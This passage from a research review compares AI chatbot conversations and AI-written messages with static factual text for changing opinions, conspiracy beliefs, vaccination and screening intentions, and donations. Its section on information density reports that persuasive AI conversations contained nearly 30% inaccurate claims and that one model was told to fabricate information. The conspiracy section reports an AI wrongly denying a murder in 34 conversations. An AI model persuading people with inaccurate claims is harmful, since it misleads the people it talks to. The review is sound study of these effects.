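Together, the two experiments make it doubtful that dialogue alone explains the OceanChat result. The conversation in that study added both a voice and an exchange to the story. In the avatar experiment, the spoken version had a detectable effect on product choice, but a typed exchange without a character or voice did not. Neither study included a typed conversation with the whale or a recording of the whale telling its story, which would separate the effect of the voice from that of the exchange.

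Even the unnamed woman and the chatbot differed in several ways. The woman was an avatar with a face and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing. The company ElevenLabs supplied the spoken sessions, while Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the typed replies. An automated analysis, which the researchers did not check against human judgement, labelled 84% of the chatbot's passages as prompts for reflection, compared with 72% of the unnamed woman's. The two may therefore have said somewhat different things, even though they had the same facts.

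Earlier evidence on voices and faces is mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual-reality study in which a visible agent strengthened people's sense that someone was present but didn't reliably change their choice of snacks. In another study, people met an AI version of their future selves as text, a voice or an avatar, and all three formats had similar effects.

The four avatars did not differ detectably in their effect on product choice. But only the whale, presented as a suffering animal, clearly improved attitudes to green consumption compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points on a 7-point scale. It also improved them by 0.31 points more than the unnamed woman did. A first-person character may therefore affect what people say they value even when it adds little effect on what they pick in a mock shop. The whale was also cuter and more unusual than the woman, and the experiment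 measured neither quality.

### What the missing factual text leaves open

The avatar experiment didn't test static factual text, so it can't show that an avatar changes choices more than plain information does. One avatar told a participant that a refill pouch uses about 75% less plastic than a new bottle. Someone who reads that sentence just before choosing a shampoo might well pick the refill without talking to anyone.

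The text chatbot's lack of effect doesn't show how a static fact sheet would have performed, because the chatbot spent much of its time asking people to reflect and gave most figures only on request. A page listing the packaging facts might have done as well as the avatars, or it might have had no effect.

The mock shop also makes any message about packaging more likely to work, because the conversation dealt with packaging, the products differed in packaging, and the greener choice cost nothing extra. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that speaking with an avatar may have made the topic more prominent or made people keener to choose what they thought the researchers wanted.

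The avatars had no detectable advantage in the share of a study bonus that participants said they would give to a climate cause. The five conversation groups differed from the control group by between −2.3 and 1.4 percentage points. There was also no detectable change in participants' willingness to share climate information, their policy support, or how distant climate change seemed to them.

These null results don't rule out a small effect. With about 95 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 SD, but it could easily have missed one of 0.18 SD, the gain from the best donation message in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy.

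### Differences between readers

An average can also obscure opposite effects on different people. Plechatá, Makransky and Böhm compared AI-driven climate communication with text in a laboratory study of 178 people. Intentions to protect the environment and to prepare for climate change rose after both formats. The text worked better for people who were highly curious about climate change, and the AI worked better for people who were not.

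The pattern is plausible, since someone who already wants to know more may get through a page of information faster than a conversation. But if the sample is split evenly by format and by high or low curiosity, each of the four subgroups has only about 45 people, so the result could easily have arisen by chance. The rise after both formats is also weak evidence that either worked, because the untreated group improved so much in the mock shop.

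In a second study, Plechatá and colleagues looked at whether people would engage with the material. The 295 online participants found the AI-driven version more engaging than a comprehensive scientific climate report, particularly if they had little curiosity about climate change or did not see it as much of a threat. A comprehensive report is easy to beat on engagement, and a short, well-written fact sheet might have come closer.

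If the pattern holds, whether AI beats a static factual text depends partly on whom the researchers recruit. The text could work better for curious readers and the AI for indifferent ones, so an even mix of the two could show no overall difference even though the format mattered for both groups.

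## Testing conversation against fixed text on policy support and beliefs

The ocean and avatar experiments had at most about 300 people in each group. Experiments on political opinions have been much larger, so they can detect smaller differences between the effects of a conversation and a text. They mostly measure opinions and beliefs, not actions, and their fixed text is often a persuasive message written by an AI. Only a few use plain facts instead.

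### A 200-word message and a nine-minute conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after the task. Most talked with a language model meant to change their view. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than its static message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

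Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the static message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. The message takes about a minute to read and had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A campaign might change more minds with the message if it can get many more people to read it than to talk with a chatbot.

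The comparison doesn't show why conversation did better. It gave people more to read, took more of their time and let them raise objections.

### Information density and accuracy

To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

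The researchers also measured information density by counting the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion on average. At that rate, 10 to 12 extra claims would account for the whole gap in persuasion between conversation and the static message.

That calculation assumes the claims themselves caused the change. The experiment randomised the AI's instructions, not the number of claims, and telling an AI to use evidence may also make it more direct. The correlation between density and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

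One result also doesn't fit the claim-counting explanation well. The researchers had some models generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as better arguments.

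Information-dense conversations were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

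The false claims don't seem to explain why these conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, persuasion did not increase detectably. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But if the result holds, a fact sheet would lose little persuasive power by leaving out the false claims.

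### Slowing the AI down

The 2026 study of expert persuaders came closer to changing the amount of information directly. When the AI was slowed to human pace, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it lost its lead over coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the same kind of AI at full speed moved opinions 4.2 points further than the slowed AI (interval 2.8 to 5.5).

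The full-speed AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the slowed AI's averaged 55 words and took about a minute and a half. Conversations with both lasted about six and a half turns, so participants had about as many chances to object and get an answer. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower out of 100 for strong arguments and for teaching them something, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for making them feel understood. Giving people less information therefore probably explains much of the lost persuasion, though waiting 90 seconds for a short reply may also have put them off.

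However, cutting the number of claims by two-thirds reduced the effect by less than a third. Compared with an unrelated chat, the full-speed AI moved people by about 14 points and the slowed one by nearly 10. Later claims may add less than earlier ones. If so, a short fact sheet could have much of the effect of a long one.

The coached debaters also did well with few claims. Coaching raised their average by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies about 4.5 after coaching. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. The quality or relevance of their claims may have made up for the smaller number.

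### Experiments that found no gain from conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no detectable benefit from a conversation. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
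- a single message tailored to the person's background and political views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change and was told not to add arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Most of the persuasive treatments shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration, which would be expected if new arguments cause much of the persuasion. People's stated willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position followed a similar pattern.

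Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument that each participant received. The summaries overlapped heavily across the four formats, so the direct conversation mostly added back-and-forth to a similar argument. Comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message comes closest to testing the effect of that back-and-forth, because the AI knew people's backgrounds in both.

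The null result does not rule out an advantage for conversation of the same relative size as in Britain. The researchers estimated that the American experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If conversation added 41% to 52% to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, as in Britain, the gain would be about 1 to 2 points, which the experiments could have missed.

The two sets of experiments agree more closely on personalisation. In the British study, giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

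In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) matched the information in the two formats more deliberately. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people meet it. In the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o wrote articles that refuted rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people remaining on voter rolls. Some voters read the articles, and others discussed the same material with a chatbot that followed a script but could answer questions. The control groups got an article or a chat on another election topic, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

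Pooled across formats, the prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points among 5,191 voters. Linegar and colleagues report that articles and chatbots had comparable effects on belief in the rumours, although they had predicted in their preregistration that chatbots would do better. The estimated gain in confidence that the national vote would be counted accurately was larger with the chatbot.

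The formats' similar results are only weak evidence that they are equally effective. The researchers assigned about 90% of people to the chatbot side, leaving only 624 on the article side, including the control group. The precision of the pooled result implies a margin of error of about a third of a point for the difference between the formats. That is as large as the effect itself, so the study could easily have failed to detect a chatbot twice as effective as the article. The researchers acknowledge that their design can detect only large differences.

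### Conspiracy beliefs about breaking events

Two experiments compared an AI conversation with static factual text, and the conversation had the larger effect in both. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042). They collected the data within about a week and a half of each event.

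Participants described their suspicions in their own words, and an AI condensed these into a statement, which participants rated from 0 to 100. Half then talked with a version of Google's Gemini model that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a reminder that accurate information matters, followed by 15 fact-checked, sourced points about the event. The remaining quarter debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

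| Reduction in belief in the person's own theory | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation compared with unrelated chat | 6.95 points | 7.48 points |
| Conversation compared with fact sheet | 5.60 points (1.48 to 9.72) | 6.48 points (3.43 to 9.52) |
| Fact sheet compared with unrelated chat (by subtraction) | 1.35 points | 1.00 point |

The fact sheet did little better than a chat about pets, possibly because it listed what was known without answering any particular theory. Someone who suspects an inside job could read a bare account of security failures and become more suspicious. The AI could explain why such failures don't show that anyone planned the attack.

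A large stock of evidence can't explain the result in the Trump experiment, because little was known about the gunman and the AI's only information about the event was a set of facts in its instructions. The AI used factual argument less than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution about what was still unknown, asked questions or pointed people to credible sources. In the Kirk experiment, where more was known and the AI could also search the web, its approach was closer to the one it used for older theories.

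Facts seem to matter more for those older theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), one version of the AI had to persuade people without evidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. Costello and colleagues say that experiments of this kind showed relevant facts and evidence to be the key ingredient. The two findings are compatible if an AI needs facts to rebut a developed theory but can weaken a new one by pointing out how little supports it.

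The main outcome measure favoured the conversation because people rated the same theory that the AI had just argued against. On the broader question of whether there was a cover-up, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was 5.92 points in the Kirk experiment and 3.20 points in the Trump experiment, where the interval just included zero. Neither experiment detected that the conversation increased trust in the official explanation more than the fact sheet did.

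Dropout was also uneven in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit during the persuasive conversation and nobody quit after being assigned the fact sheet. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, a cautious choice. When they calculated Lee bounds as well, the conversation's advantage over the fact sheet remained in the Kirk experiment, but the wider intervals for the Trump experiment included zero. The Kirk experiment was also larger and preregistered, so it is the stronger evidence.

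In 34 conversations, the AI also wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, an error that a checked fact sheet would avoid. The murder happened after the AI's training data ended, and including the correct facts in its instructions didn't always prevent the error.

### Climate conversations and their comparison texts

Climate studies have used less consistent comparisons. According to the review in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Czarnek and colleagues compared conversations about climate scepticism with an unrelated chat, while Hornsey and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a press release summarising a climate science report. Both teams found that conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism, but in Hornsey's study the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

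*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* reports an experiment with 1,201 people who were already concerned about climate change. Those who talked with a tailored chatbot had stronger intentions to take high-impact actions than those who searched the web, by 0.22 SD. The tailored chatbot's advantage over the other two groups is less certain. The difference from people who did nothing narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference from users of an ordinary chatbot was also not significant.

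Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the stronger intentions, since users of the tailored chatbot were not reliably better than web searchers at ranking actions by their effect on emissions. The chatbot may have helped more by suggesting actions that suited a person's circumstances, for example by not recommending electric cars to someone who doesn't drive. Support for climate policies was almost the same in all four groups, and the researchers did not measure participants' later behaviour.

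### What could explain the split

Four differences could explain why conversation beat fixed text in some experiments but not others: how much information people received, how well it addressed their own objections, how much time they spent and which model was used. Each experiment's design separates only some of these factors.

| Comparison | Information | Replies to objections | Time | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
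| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: conversation or 200-word message | Not matched | Conversation only | Not matched | Same |
| Argyle and colleagues: direct conversation or tailored message | Similar main arguments | Conversation only | Not matched | Same |
| Linegar and colleagues: chatbot or article | Closely matched | Chatbot only | Not matched | Same |
| Costello and colleagues: conversation or fact sheet | Same event, amount not matched | Conversation only | Not matched | AI only in the conversation |
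| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: full-speed or slowed AI | Deliberately reduced | Both | Similar number of turns | Same kind |

Differences in information are the best-supported explanation for conversation's advantage over fixed text in changing opinions about policy. Conversation had a clear advantage over the 200-word message, which was not matched to it for information. It had no detectable advantage in the two studies that came closest to matching the information, though those studies were less able to detect a small one. When the AI was slowed down, it made fewer claims and had a smaller effect. But none of these experiments gave readers a fixed text with as many claims as a full-speed conversation.

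Tailoring a message to the reader may matter more for conspiracy beliefs than for policy support. Many different facts can bear on whether a tax should rise, so a general text has a good chance of including one that moves a given reader. Belief in a conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific suspicions, and a general fact sheet may address none of them. This could explain why the fact sheets about the two shootings had so little effect, but the experiments can't confirm it because the AI also argued a case, while the fact sheets only listed facts.

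The small effects of personalisation don't rule this explanation out. In some of the British conversations, the AI received the person's own reasons for their opinion in advance, which added little. But an AI without that information could still learn people's objections during the conversation and answer them, so the experiments tested only the value of knowing about someone beforehand.

None of the researchers assigned people to spend more or less time on the same material. People who talked with the slowed AI waited a total of about ten minutes for its replies and still changed their opinions less than people who talked with the full-speed version. Extra time alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of conversation, although time spent reading and thinking about arguments may matter.

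The choice of model can matter as much as the format. In one of the British experiments, a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, about the same as the gain from conversation over a static message. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, which was older still and may have gained less from conversation. But the election-rumour study also used GPT-4o, and the researchers found no clear advantage for the chatbot on rumour belief, so a weaker model can't be the whole explanation for such results.

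## Choosing a strong comparison: official health information

Health researchers often already have a strong comparison text, because government agencies and medical journals publish information about vaccines and screening that clinics can hand out. Researchers who study breaking news have to put together a fact sheet themselves.

### HPV vaccination: chatbots against government web pages

The human papillomavirus (HPV) is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and throat cancers, and a vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers caused by HPV. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada through two online survey platforms. Each had a child aged about 11 to 17 who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the vaccine. On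 average, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. They gave this first answer about a week before the experiment, which made it harder for them to remember their answer and report a change to please the researchers.

The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups of about 324:

- no message
- official text from their own country's health authorities, 589 to 680 words long
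- a "default" chatbot, the model GPT-4o answering in its usual paragraphs and bullet points
- a "conversational" chatbot, the same model limited to three sentences per reply.

Both chatbots were instructed to encourage vaccination and given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating the child. Parents had to spend at least three minutes with the text or the chatbot. They spent 69 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the official text.

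Compared with no message, the official text raised intentions by 13.5 points (d = 0.53), the default chatbot by 12.1 (d = 0.48) and the conversational chatbot by 8.4 (d = 0.33). These d values look larger than most others in this field because the researchers divided by the standard deviation left after adjusting for parents' first answers, about 25 points. Dividing by the full standard deviation of 34 points would reduce the official text's d to 0.39.

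The default chatbot did 1.4 points worse than the official text (interval −5.9 to 3.2), so it may have been slightly better or somewhat worse. The conversational chatbot did 5.1 points worse (interval −9.4 to −0.7), a difference that chance probably doesn't explain. The official text was also the only one of the three with a detectable effect on intentions after 45 days.

If the researchers had left out the official text, they would have reported that two chatbots persuaded hesitant parents. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

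Dropout probably made the chatbots look a little better than they were. After opening the second survey, 39 parents in the default group and 33 in the conversational group left without reporting their intentions, compared with 9 in the official-text group. The researchers statistically estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. If the parents who left had gained nothing from their text or chatbot, the official text's lead over the default chatbot would grow from 1.4 to about 2 points.

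By contrast, the results of a larger American trial slightly favoured AI. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 people who had an unvaccinated child or no children yet. They talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, or talked with the AI about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI conversation about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5.

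The AI's lead of about 2 points over the brochure was not statistically significant. The p-values imply confidence intervals of roughly −1 to 5 points for both sons and daughters, so a small advantage is quite possible. The AI was also more likely than the brochure to produce changes of more than 30 points, though the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

Sehgal and colleagues describe an earlier American trial with a result more favourable to AI. A GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did, but the parents spent much longer with the chatbot, which may explain the difference.

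### Bowel cancer screening: an AI pamphlet based on the expert text

Doctors can screen for colorectal (bowel) cancer with a colonoscopy, examining the bowel with a camera after the patient has emptied it with laxatives. A stool test is simpler, because people collect a sample at home and send it to a laboratory. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) asked 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 how likely they were to have each test within a year. As far as they knew, none of the participants had been screened before.

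One group read a 642-word page for patients from *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. A second read a static AI message of about the same length. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the full text of the *JAMA* page and asked it to write a persuasive pamphlet suited to the reader's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, health and last doctor's visit. A third group talked with a chatbot that had the same personal details and was told to use motivational interviewing, the questioning style that did poorly in Argyle and colleagues' political experiments. The control group read a story about a cat and a dog in a storm. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

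This trial comes closer than most to testing the effect of how a message is written, because the expert text and the AI pamphlet had the same length and drew on the same facts. But the *JAMA* page explains the benefits and harms of screening without favouring any test, while the pamphlet argues for screening. One sample pamphlet, for a conservative man of 48, presents screening as part of being a responsible husband and neighbour who protects "faith, family, freedom".

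Compared with the story, the expert text raised intentions to take a stool test by 7.5 points, the pamphlet by 12.9 and the chatbot by 13.8. The pamphlet raised them 5.3 points more than the expert text did (interval about 1 to 9), and the chatbot 6.2 points more (about 2 to 11). For colonoscopy, the expert text raised intentions by 5.3 points, the pamphlet by 5.9 and the chatbot by 4.6, with no detectable differences among them.

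The evidence for the stool-test advantage is fairly strong but not conclusive. When the researchers compared only how much each group's answers had changed, the pamphlet's lead shrank to 4.2 points, with an interval that just touched zero. The main analysis is probably more reliable, because the expert-text group happened to start with intentions about 6 points lower than the two AI groups. People who give unusually low first answers tend to give higher ones the second time, whatever they read, and in a simple comparison of changes that rise would look like an effect of the expert text.

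Participants spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the pamphlet, but the researchers detected no benefit from the extra time. The chatbot was 0.9 points ahead of the pamphlet for stool tests (interval −3.8 to 5.6) and 1.3 points behind for colonoscopy (−5.1 to 2.5). Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether the two formats were equivalent, meaning that they differed by less than about 4 points, but could not establish that they were. The trial also stopped recruiting before it reached the planned 1,096 people. Conversation may therefore still have a modest benefit, and a chatbot with better interviewing skills might show one. This chatbot mostly asked for details or gave information, and brought up people's values in only 4% of its turns.

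| Outcome and AI format | AI compared with no relevant message | AI compared with official or expert text |
|---|---|---|
| HPV, default chatbot | +12.1 points | −1.4, not distinguishable from chance |
| HPV, conversational chatbot | +8.4 | −5.1 |
| HPV, larger American trial, sons | +9.7 | +1.7, not distinguishable from chance |
| HPV, larger American trial, daughters | +7.7 | +2.2, not distinguishable from chance |
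| Stool test, pamphlet | +12.9 | +5.3 |
| Stool test, chatbot | +13.8 | +6.2 |
| Colonoscopy, pamphlet | +5.9 | +0.5, not distinguishable from chance |
| Colonoscopy, chatbot | +4.6 | −0.8, not distinguishable from chance |

AI shows a clear gain in every comparison where the control group received no relevant message. Compared with text that a clinic might hand out anyway, AI has a clear advantage only for stool tests.

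### Why AI beat one official text and not the other

The AI was about equally persuasive in the two trials by Sehgal's team. The default chatbot raised intentions to vaccinate by 12.1 points, and the two AI formats raised intentions to take a stool test by 12.9 and 13.8 points. The official texts differed much more. The HPV pages raised intentions by 13.5 points and the *JAMA* page by 7.5. The AI was 1 point behind the official text in the vaccine trial and 5 or 6 points ahead in the stool-test trial, mostly because the official text was less persuasive in the second case.

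The HPV pages may simply have been more persuasive. One of the American sources is titled "Reasons to Get Vaccinated", which suggests a case for the vaccine more than a neutral summary. The British page required about six years of schooling to read, the American material about nine, and the *JAMA* page nearly eleven. The *JAMA* page also states that, for people in their late forties, experts have only moderate certainty of a moderate benefit, and the participants' average age was 52. This information is honest and useful, but it is unlikely to prompt many people to ask for a test.

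Vaccination and screening are different decisions, so comparing the trials can't prove that the writing made the difference. A direct test would need a third text, a pamphlet based on the *JAMA* page that a skilled health writer had tried to make as persuasive as the AI's. If that pamphlet did as well as the AI's, the advantage would come from persuasive writing in general, and AI would only make it cheaper to produce.

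Tailoring is another possible reason, but the HPV chatbots were tailored too, and they did no better than a page that was the same for everyone in the country. They were given the parent's main objection to the vaccine, which seems more useful for persuasion than someone's age and politics. The screening trial had no untailored AI message, so it can't show how much the personal details added.

A trial without AI gives some reason for doubt. ACP's *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025) describes a study at 41 American clinics in which patients received either a standard decision aid or one with information about their own risk of bowel cancer. The personal information had no apparent effect on whether they completed screening within six months, although it increased stool testing in one of the two health systems (Cavallo, 2025, *Study Finds Personalized Risk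 Messages Had No Effect*).

Length explains little of the stool-test result, since the pamphlet was as long as the expert text and did about as well as a chatbot that wrote 1,226 words on average. Length may matter more in the HPV trial, where the conversational chatbot wrote only 373 words, fewer than the official pages contained, and was the least persuasive of the three. That fits the evidence from politics that conversations with more information change more minds, though the default chatbot's lead over the conversational one may be due to chance.

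Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best when a decision is unfamiliar and easy to act on. Many people know little about stool tests, so a message can tell them more, but they may already have firm views about the discomfort of a colonoscopy. The same people rated both tests and started with similar intentions for each, so differences between participants can't explain the contrast between the tests.

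A simpler explanation is that the AI promoted the easier test. An automated analysis found that the pamphlets regularly emphasised non-invasive options and the convenience of stool tests. In a sample conversation, the chatbot compared how long each test takes, and the man replied that he would probably skip the colonoscopy and was more likely to do the stool test. Someone who plans to take a stool test also has less reason to plan a colonoscopy, so an effective screening message can raise one intention without raising the other.

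The required three minutes of reading helped the official texts in both trials, because many people would otherwise glance at a government page and leave. Neil Sehgal made this point to Penn Engineering and added that chatbots are more interactive. The requirement probably also helped the AI pamphlet, which was a page of text too. Newer models have since overtaken the OpenAI models used in all of these trials, so a current model might do better against the same pages.

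### Trials that recorded a vaccination or a screening test

Intentions are a weak substitute for behaviour here. The researchers in Sehgal's HPV trial also asked parents after 45 days whether their child had received the vaccine, and detected no increase in vaccination in any group. The odds of vaccination were 1.09 times as high after the default chatbot as after the official text (interval 0.62 to 1.92). Too few children had been vaccinated to rule out a large advantage for either the chatbot or the text. American parents could also click a link to book a pharmacy appointment, but hardly anyone did, and nobody in the official-text group.

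The only language-model trial that measured vaccination from official records took place in China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomised 180 school classes and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on a checked database of information about the vaccine's safety, its price and where to get it. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

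In the chatbot group, 7.1% of the girls received the vaccine or had an appointment for it, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of that difference was in appointments, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and 1 in the other, or 1.3% and 0.1%. The vaccine most parents wanted was scarce, with waits of half a year or longer, so two weeks was a short time to get it.

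The trial doesn't show that the AI did better than plain information would have. The comparison group got no text beyond the usual promotion, while the chatbot group also received a link every four days, which reminded them of the vaccine. Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. But 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. The chatbot and its reminders may have helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate act on that willingness. A leaflet with the same practical details, sent just as often, might have had some of the same effect.

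No completed trial seems to have compared language-model messages with standard health information and used official records to measure health behaviour. Sehgal's HPV trial had the right comparison but relied on parents' reports, and the Chinese trial had records but a weak comparison. Other chatbots in China have increased pneumonia vaccination and HIV self-testing, according to Sehgal and colleagues, but those systems followed fixed rules or mixed several methods, and were part of organised health services. A trial registration listed by Syfrah describes a better test, in which parents of junior high school girls would receive a vaccine chatbot, scientific videos, both or neither, and researchers would measure vaccination rates. Comparing the chatbot with the videos would show whether AI adds anything to fixed information, but the trial has no published results yet.

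For now, estimates of the practical benefit depend on assumptions. Sehgal and colleagues calculate that the screening pamphlet might lift 3,200 of every 10,000 reluctant adults past the halfway point of the colonoscopy scale, assuming that 20% would pass it without any message. In their trial, only about 3% of the reluctant people in the control group did. With that baseline, the same odds ratio gives a gain of roughly 900 per 10,000. The gain over the expert text is about 500 per 10,000 and is not distinguishable from chance.

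Not all of those people would go on to have the test. Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which 80% of those who intended to have a similar examination later attended. But the people in that study had formed the intention for their own reasons, and an intention reported minutes after reading a pamphlet may be less firm.

Fixed messages by human writers are a demanding comparison because some have changed recorded behaviour. In Boston University's *A 680000 person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, 22 text-message reminders raised flu vaccination among pharmacy customers by an average of 2 percentage points. In a Brooklyn clinic network, up to three automated texts raised stool-test completion to 58.9%, compared with 49.8% among patients who got a nurse's phone call (AJMC, 2026).

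Timing can matter as much as wording. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* contrasts two trials in Catalonia's screening programme. In one, text reminders to people who had asked for a stool-test kit but not returned it raised completion from 53.7% to 64.2%. In the other, the programme texted everyone who had not responded to an invitation, but participation did not improve and the researchers ended the trial early.

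## Measuring donations with real money

Donations are easier to record than vaccinations or screening tests. Researchers can give participants some money, show them a message and see within minutes how much they donate to a charity. But the same message can have a large effect or none, depending on how the researchers set up the choice.

### Three figures from one decision

In the simplest design, people either keep a bonus or give all of it away, as parents did with their $0.50 in the letters trial. The only outcome to measure is then the share who give. In most other experiments, people can give any part of the money, which produces three figures: the share who give, the average gift among those who do, and the average across everyone, counting people who keep it all as zero.

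One of these figures can rise while another falls. Suppose 100 people read a fact sheet, another 100 read an AI appeal, and each has a £1 bonus.

| | Fact sheet | AI appeal |
|---|---|---|
| People who give | 50 | 70 |
| Average gift among donors | 60p | 50p |
| Average across everyone | 30p | 35p |

The average gift among donors was 10p lower after the AI appeal than after the fact sheet, although the appeal made nobody less generous. Fifty people gave 60p, as they would have done after the fact sheet. Another 20, who would otherwise have given nothing, gave 25p each, which pulled the average down. If the choice had been all or nothing, those 20 might have kept their £1, and the appeal would have appeared to have no effect.

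The share of participants who give and the average donation across all participants both compare the full randomised groups. The average among donors covers only the people who gave, and the message influences who gives. The letters trial has the same weakness because it analysed only parents who had opened both scenarios.

### Who pays, and how much

In some experiments, participants can't keep the money and must divide it between two charities. This tests whether a message shifts money from one charity to the other, but not whether it makes people more willing to give.

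The options on a donation form also affect giving. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) let donors split their gift between their favourite charity and one that experts recommend as highly effective. This option raised donations to the effective charity by 76%, without any AI. All participants except those who could give only to their favourite charity also read a short, accurate description of the effective one, a programme that treats parasitic worms. Caviola and Greene told them that experts considered it about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. A text like that would make a good comparison condition for an AI appeal.

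If the stake is too small or the participants are too generous, nearly everyone gives the maximum, and even a much more persuasive message can hardly raise donations. For example, in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a study of chatbot fundraising, 81.6% of participants from a university's research pool were willing to donate the full $10.

Researchers can offer a larger stake cheaply by holding a lottery and carrying out only the winner's decision. However, promising to give away £30 of a prize costs less than giving away £30, because most people who promise this will never have to pay.

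People may also give away a bonus from a researcher more easily than money they think of as their own. *Donations in the digital age*, a registered trial at the University of Bern due to end in February 2027, partly addresses this problem by having participants earn the money in a task. They then decide how much to donate through a plain form, a chatbot or a chat with a person. The plan for *Charitable Giving Chatbot on Facebook* goes further by recording both what 20,000 people say they will give and what they actually donate. The donations would be measured with a tracking pixel, a piece of code that registers payments on a website.

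### Redirecting a dollar to a more effective charity

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked about 1,950 Americans to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which independent evaluators rate among the most effective charities in the world. Participants divided the dollar twice. In between, one group talked with a language model that argued for the malaria charity, another read a static persuasive message written by a language model, and a third had a control conversation.

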